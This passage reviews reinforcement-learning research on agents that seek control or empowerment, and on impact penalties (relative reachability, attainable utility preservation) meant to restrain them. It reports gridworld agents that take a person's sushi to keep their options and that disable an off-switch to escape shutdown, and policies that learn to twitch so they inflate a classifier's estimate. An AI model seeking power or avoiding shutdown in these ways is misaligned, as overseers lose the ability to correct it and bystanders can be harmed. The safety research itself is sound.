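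The new instructions had to match the behavior. Shuffling them between groups, while keeping the attempts and scores the same, cut success at closing a microwave from 94% to 0%. Rewording the original instruction or assigning random rewards helped very little.

Relabeling for language-model agents can work without changing the model. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025), an agent builds a library of written advice from its past attempts at computer tasks. After a failure, a language model writes a new task that the agent's behavior would have solved, and the agent attempts it. If the agent succeeds, its behavior enters the library as advice on what to do, rather than only as a mistake to avoid. Relabeling raised the share of successful attempts in the material used to build the library from 50% to about 66%.

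| Benchmark and model | No library | Library without relabeling | Library with relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, desktop tasks (o3) | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| OSWorld, desktop tasks (GPT-5.2) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service (o4-mini) | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench (o4-mini) | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

Building the library took about 40% more calls to the language model with relabeling than without it. Having the agent attempt the new task helps guard against mistaking luck for skill, because a fluke is unlikely to happen twice. Since everything the agent has learned is in the library, people can read it and delete advice they don't like.

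Modirshanechi and colleagues proved a link between goal-reaching and control, but the link is weaker when goals are given as descriptions, because their exact theorem requires each outcome to count for only one goal. A robot that puts tape in a bowl has carried out "put the tape in the bowl", "move the tape" and many other instructions at once. When nobody can list the goals, it's also unclear which states are well placed for reaching them.

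### What survives training on a new reward

A goal-trained network can also be reused by training it further on a new task. This is the hardest of the working tests if the new reward opposes a control drive.

Research on this kind of fine-tuning has mostly focused on whether abilities survive, and often they don't. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes agents that start out competent at both the early and late parts of a task. While such an agent practices the early part, its skill at the late part deteriorates, often catastrophically, because it rarely gets that far. Methods that protect the old knowledge doubled the best previous result for neural networks on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) raises the concern that the new task's learning signal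 can quickly overwrite exploration skills.

If useful skills disappear this easily, a useless preference might too. But the two could fade at different rates, because a skill depends on many parts of a network continuing to work together, while a preference might need only a slight bias toward some actions. Methods that protect old skills would probably also protect old preferences.

One result from Xu and colleagues bears more directly on preferences. At first, their robot tended to go for a mug when told to close the microwave. Relabeling rewarded some of this behavior under other instructions, such as "put the mug inside the microwave". By the time the robot had learned to close the microwave 94% of the time, it no longer went for the mug when told to do so. If rewarding an action under one instruction made the robot value it in general, it should have kept going for the mug. This is modest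 evidence against the view that useful means become ends, since it comes from a single task and reaching for a mug isn't the same as seeking options.

No published experiment seems to test whether goal-reaching pretraining leaves a preference for states with many options. The closest is *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), in which the agent first trains with empowerment as the reward and then moves to a task that differs only in its reward. The designers gave that agent a drive for control, so the experiment doesn't show whether goal-reaching would have produced one.

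Behavioral foundation models learn a family of policies without any task reward, and a user can then ask for a policy that suits a particular reward. According to *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), the resulting policy usually isn't expected to be optimal. If pretraining did leave a preference for well-connected states, that preference could contribute to the gap between this policy and the best one, but the gap can have many other causes.

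A proper comparison would need at least four groups of agents with the same network and the same amount of experience on the new task.

| Pretraining | What the group would tell us |
|---|---|
| None | How agents behave on the new task without any earlier training |
| Random goals, known from the start, with relabeling | Whether ordinary goal training leaves a preference |
| Random goals, announced late | Whether a preference that training did reward survives |
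| Empowerment as the reward | How quickly a deliberate control drive fades |

Whether a preference lasts would depend heavily on the new task. Suppose the robot in the corridor now earns 1 for every step it spends in cell 1. With γ = 0.9, staying there gives a discounted return of 10, and a single trip to cell 3 and back reduces that by 2.71. Training should quickly remove a habit that loses this much reward. A preference that only decides between two equally good routes loses no reward, so the robot has no reason to drop it. The experiment should therefore include both tasks where the preference reduces reward and tasks where it doesn't, since the first kind alone could easily miss a weak preference that lasts.

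The researchers would also have to separate a preference for options from a habit of visiting certain places. They could close the exits of the old junction after pretraining and open new ones elsewhere. An agent that seeks options should move to the new junction once it has learned the new layout. The researchers could call a preference persistent only if it remained well after the agents without pretraining had stopped improving.

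## Reuse of goal values as a reward or a penalty

One group in that proposed comparison would earn reward for empowerment itself. Goal values make such a reward easy to build. Suppose a new policy in the corridor earns, on every step, the average goal value of the cell it occupies. With γ = 0.9, staying in cell 3 gives a total discounted reward of 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.95 + … = 9.5, and staying in cell 1 gives 8.6. The best policy is to move to the middle and stay there, even without a commanded goal. Researchers have built agents on this principle, and they have also built the reverse, an agent that loses reward when it changes what it could still achieve.

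### A second policy that seeks control

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues train two policies at the same time. The skill policy carries out skills, much as a goal-conditioned policy carries out commands. The control-seeking policy takes no skill or goal as input, and its reward is an estimate of how much the skill policy could do from the current state.

A skill, z, is a random direction in an abstract space, and it has no meaning until training gives it one. When a skill starts in state s₀ and the agent later occupies state s₊, a classifier estimates the probability q(z | s₀, s₊) that z was the skill in use. The skill policy's reward is

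log [ q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z) ]

where p(z) is the probability of picking z in the first place. If the later state reveals nothing about the skill, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0. If eight equally likely skills lead to eight different rooms, the classifier can be certain, the ratio is 8 and the reward is 3 bits. That is also the robot's empowerment in the earlier building with eight rooms.

V(s, z) is the discounted average of this reward for a skill that starts in s. Averaging over skills gives the main formula:

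control(s) = average of V(s, z) over random skills z ≤ E_pot(s)

The right-hand side is potential empowerment, the most control that any set of skills could exert from s. If the values are accurate, the estimate can't exceed potential empowerment, because weak skills and a poor classifier only lower the estimate. The control-seeking policy maximizes the discounted sum of control(s) over the states it visits. In practice, the algorithm averages over eight random skills.

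The estimate is only useful in places where the agent has practiced its skills, so each training episode has two stages:

1. The control-seeking policy acts for 100 steps.
2. The program picks a random skill, and the skill policy carries it out from wherever the agent now is. This lasts 300 steps in the robot simulations and up to 900 in the game Craftax-Classic.

The agent therefore practices its skills where the control-seeking policy takes it, and the improved estimates then guide that policy further.

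In the robot simulations, the system also uses a form of hindsight relabeling, applied to skills instead of goals. The algorithm treats an earlier state of the episode as the start of a skill and replaces the recorded skill with the one that scores best on what followed. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias and makes some skills collapse into one another. They switched relabeling off in Craftax-Classic, where the most elaborate behavior appeared, so relabeling can't have produced that behavior.

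### Where the agents went

The researchers chose which parts of the state counted as something to control.

| Environment | What counted | Where the control-seeking policy went | What the skills then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot in a walled arena | All 42 features of the state | The center of the arena | Walked off in different directions |
| AntSoccer, the same robot and arena | The position of a ball | The ball | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
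| BuilderBench, a gripper and three cubes | The positions of the cubes | Behind the cubes | Knocked them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter | The player's inventory | Toward materials and tools | Mined, crafted and built |

The agent in Craftax-Classic unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after about a billion steps. The best earlier method that explored without outside reward reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The count includes achievements from both stages of the episode. In one episode that Ji and colleagues illustrate, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword while following the control-seeking policy. Using the skills that branched off from there, it made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace and defeated an enemy.

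The agents also avoided or killed zombies and skeletons, which is consistent with a reward for control because a dead player has none. Early in training, one agent enclosed itself in a "house" of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft, so the reward for control had an effect beyond encouraging survival.

The examples of tool use, shelter and survival each come from a single training run. An appendix adds one selected episode of building from each of the other four runs. These episodes suggest that the behavior wasn't a fluke of one run, but they don't show how often it happened. The achievement count is more reliable because it averages five runs, each tested in 128 new worlds.

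Ji and colleagues compared their system in the robot simulations with two older methods, VIM and LatentGCE, which estimate control over fixed sequences of actions instead of skills. VIM was unstable and barely moved the ant. LatentGCE also left the ant near its starting point when control over the whole state counted. When the ant did reach the ball, it kicked the ball into a corner, where it could do less with it. In BuilderBench, both methods disturbed the cubes but failed to stay near them. Neither method had complete public code, so the team rebuilt both, which could account for some of the performance gap. On two simple test problems, the rebuilt LatentGCE found the states with the most control and VIM did not, which matches earlier reports.

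### What produced the preference

The control-seeking policy has no goal, yet it walks to the center of the arena and stays there, so it passes the simplest test for a control drive. But the designers rewarded it for doing this, so its behavior shows that a large network can learn such a drive, not that goal training produces one.

The skill policy is more informative about the three views. It learned in the same world, and its values supplied the map that the other policy followed. When it took over at the center of the arena, it left, and the estimated control fell as it moved away. This fits the view that training on skills gives an agent an ability but no preference. The evidence is incomplete because the skill policy always had a skill to carry out, so its behavior without one wasn't observed. Ji and colleagues also didn't compare against standard skill-learning methods, reasoning that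 those methods don't train a policy to seek control.

Even an explicit reward for control failed when the estimates were poor. In one variant, both policies started every episode from the same place, so the agent never practiced skills where the control-seeking policy ended up. The agent still learned skills, but its control-seeking policy no longer reached the center of the arena or consistently found the cubes.

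Other variants raised the estimate without raising control. The standard classifier can use only the difference between the encodings of the later state and the starting state. A more flexible classifier gave higher estimates in Ant, but the ant covered less ground and stayed farther from the center. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 squares of the arena with the flexible classifier and 539 with the standard one. A flexible classifier can tell skills apart by tiny twitches, and the policies then learn to twitch. Ji and colleagues limit this by adding random noise to the states that the classifier receives, so that a skill has to move something noticeably for the classifier to distinguish it.

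Inflated goal values, such as that of the button that sends a robot to a random room, would likewise mislead a policy that maximized their average.

The achievement count is also an imperfect measure of control. The skill reward includes a correction that turns the classifier's raw scores into proper probabilities, and the researchers normally phase it in during training. In Craftax-Classic, the agent unlocked the most achievements, more than nine, when they left the correction out, even though its values then no longer estimated empowerment. It unlocked far fewer when they applied the correction from the start.

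The choice of which features count matters at least as much as the algorithm. In Craftax-Classic, the researchers counted only the 12 inventory features because they didn't want the agent to seek fine control over its health or hunger, which would include skills for losing health. An agent that can gain control only through its inventory will collect things, so its resource gathering is weaker evidence than it first appears that control-seeking leads to acquisition in general.

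Ant and AntSoccer are weaker evidence for the same point than they seem, because they differ in another way. In AntSoccer, the ball starts at the center of the arena and the ant starts most of the way there, so going to the ball is much the same as going to the center. The ant's kicking and dribbling afterwards are better evidence that the choice of variables changed what the agent learned.

### The same idea with a universal value function

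Ji and colleagues expect their recipe to work with any method of learning skills, and a commanded goal can play the part of a skill. An older experiment used goals directly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave agents an extra reward for being able to reach many goals after their current task:

extra reward = β · D(s) · average of V(s, g) over goals g

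D(s) is 1 when the task ends in state s and 1 − γ otherwise, and β sets the weight of the extra reward. The average is the map of control from earlier sections, which a small two-stream universal value function supplied. The researchers wanted to discourage side effects. For example, if an agent breaks a vase while crossing a room, it can no longer put flowers in the vase if later asked to, so the average falls.

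In a small grid world with a vase on the shortest path, an agent with an extra reward based on the learned goal values broke the vase in about 12% of episodes, while an agent without that reward broke it every time.

In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a person who will eat it. The agent's task is to reach a square elsewhere, and it leaves the sushi alone if it is rewarded only for the task. When the extra reward was calculated exactly, the agent took a longer route and removed the sushi from the belt in every episode. When the reward came from the learned network, it did so 0.64 times per episode on average. Taking the person's food preserved the agent's options, because no goal that involves the sushi can be reached once somebody has eaten it.

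This is a control drive in a goal-trained system, since the task didn't require the sushi. It came from a reward that people added on top of the goal values, as it did with the agents in Craftax-Classic. That reward required only an ordinary universal value function, an average and a weight.

Krakovna and colleagues removed the drive by comparing the agent with an imaginary copy that had done nothing since the start. In a deterministic world, the agent's credit for each goal is capped at the lower of its own value and the copy's. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the copy can't reach any goal that involves it, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. Interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode, and the agent avoided side effects as well as it had before. The researchers proved that, with this comparison, an agent given only the extra reward in a deterministic world does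 best by doing nothing.

### Penalizing lost options

In the corridor, this correction reverses the robot's preference. Suppose the robot starts in cell 1 and can either stay there or move to cell 3. The table uses Krakovna and colleagues' definition of value, in which a goal already reached has a value of 1 and each step needed to reach a goal multiplies its value by 0.9.

| Goal | Value from cell 1 | Value from cell 3 | Change | Lower of the two |
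|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.81 |
| Cell 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cell 3 | 0.81 | 1 | +0.19 | 0.81 |
| Cell 4 | 0.729 | 0.9 | +0.171 | 0.729 |
| Cell 5 | 0.656 | 0.81 | +0.154 | 0.656 |
| Average | 0.819 | 0.884 | +0.065 | 0.781 |

A robot rewarded with the plain average moves from cell 1 to cell 3, where it gets 0.884 instead of 0.819. With the correction, it gets only 0.781 in cell 3, so it stays in cell 1.

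The difference between 0.819 and 0.781 is the robot's relative reachability penalty, an earlier idea from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The agent's reward becomes r − β · d, with

d(s; s′) = average of max( R(s′, g) − R(s, g), 0 ) over all states g

Here s is the agent's state, s′ is a baseline state, and R(s, g) is the value of getting from s to g, as in the table. The penalty counts losses in R relative to the baseline and ignores gains. In the corridor, only the way back to cell 1 has become longer, so the penalty is 0.19 / 5, or 0.038.

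The researchers tested the penalty in a grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box down is quickest but leaves it stuck in a corner. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer, but the agent can still move it afterwards. The agent can't restore the exact starting position in either case, because even when it can push the box back, it ends up on the other side of the box. A simpler penalty for making the starting position unreachable was therefore the same for both moves, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. The relative reachability penalty was larger for the corner move, which puts many more states out of reach, so the agent chose the longer path and performed almost perfectly.

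Penalizing a fall in empowerment could miss a loss that relative reachability would register, because relative reachability tracks each state separately. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent swapped the sushi on the belt for a vase, and the vase broke, the agent's empowerment could stay the same because the number of states it could reach might not change.

### Penalizing gains as well as losses

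Relative reachability leaves an agent free to gain control. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a stricter penalty, attainable utility preservation. It replaces the list of goal states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and it penalizes change in either direction:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) | / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

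R is the reward for the task, Q_i is the action value for auxiliary reward i, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The denominator keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different worlds, and λ sets the penalty's weight. We can apply this kind of measure to the corridor, with one auxiliary reward per cell. Moving from cell 1 to cell 3 then changes the values by 0.141 on average. That is nearly four times the relative reachability penalty, and most of it is a penalty for improving the robot's position.

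Turner and colleagues penalized gains to discourage an agent from escaping shutdown. An agent can achieve almost nothing after it is switched off, so escaping greatly increases what it can attain, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

They tested this in a grid world where the agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch, which it must do to reach its goal. The agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, but agents with relative reachability, or with a version of the new penalty that counted only losses, disabled it. The agent with the full penalty also passed four other tests, including the one with the box and one where it had to avoid bumping into a person. Every alternative failed at least one of the five tests.

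The successful version used a perfect model of the world to look nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the switch. The researchers explain this using a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. Doing nothing now and disabling the switch one step later is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore only 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown.

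λ also has to be chosen carefully. Finishing the task ends the episode, so the agent is penalized for losing all the auxiliary reward it could still have received. This reduces its reward for reaching the goal to 1 − λ, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

As few as five random reward functions were enough for the box test. Turner and colleagues infer that the values of different rewards tend to rise and fall together, since otherwise they would have needed far more to get one resembling "don't get the box stuck". Arguments that useful states become ends in themselves rely on the same pattern, but here a designer uses it to restrain an agent.

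### From small grids to a larger game

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so it quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that its reward function didn't include.

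A network compressed each view of the game to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The table compares the penalized agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while new ones appear at random | 39% | Higher |
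| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The researchers tested these agents on the levels they had trained on. They were surprised that one auxiliary reward worked so well and that four or eight did worse, which was the opposite of what happened in the small grids. They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the value of so many possible rewards that almost any one of them will reflect the damage. They suggest that this correlation between the values of different rewards might also explain why universal value functions generalize across goals. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

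### Choosing a baseline

Both penalties compare the agent with a world in which it did less, and every choice of that world causes trouble somewhere.

| Baseline | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Take the sushi from the belt, because the sushi was there at the start |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, then put it back so that it breaks as it would have anyway |
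| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leave a door open on its way out, so that the wind knocks over a vase inside |

Agents with relative reachability showed the first two behaviors in the 2018 experiments, although they didn't put the vase back if the penalty ignored delays and counted only lost options. The open door is a thought experiment from the 2020 paper. The agent incurs a penalty for opening the door because the vase will then break. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door.

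Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline handles both vase examples. An agent should undo side effects of its work, such as the open door, but not the intended result, such as a rescued vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggested comparing outcomes with a world in which the agent never acted, and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete so that it doesn't undo its success. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, because it keeps collecting reward after finishing the task.

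Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a driver on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash, so a penalty that treats the crash as normal would leave serious harm unpenalized. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes the weather. Unless the penalty is smaller for a changed breeze than for a hurricane, the agent must either do nothing or ignore the penalty.

The options these methods protect are also not the ones people care about most. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options. A person benefits only as far as their options depend on the same things. An agent might also build a helper that changes the world on its behalf while the agent's own abilities stay much the same.

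The 2025 governance proposal *AI Agents Should be Regulated* describes such penalties as still limited to fairly simple settings like grid worlds, partly because the agent must observe the full state. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of attainable utility preservation that works from the agent's beliefs about the state instead. This penalty is the fourth of five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The ordering prevents a large task reward from outweighing the penalty, which can happen when a designer adds the two together and sets λ too low.
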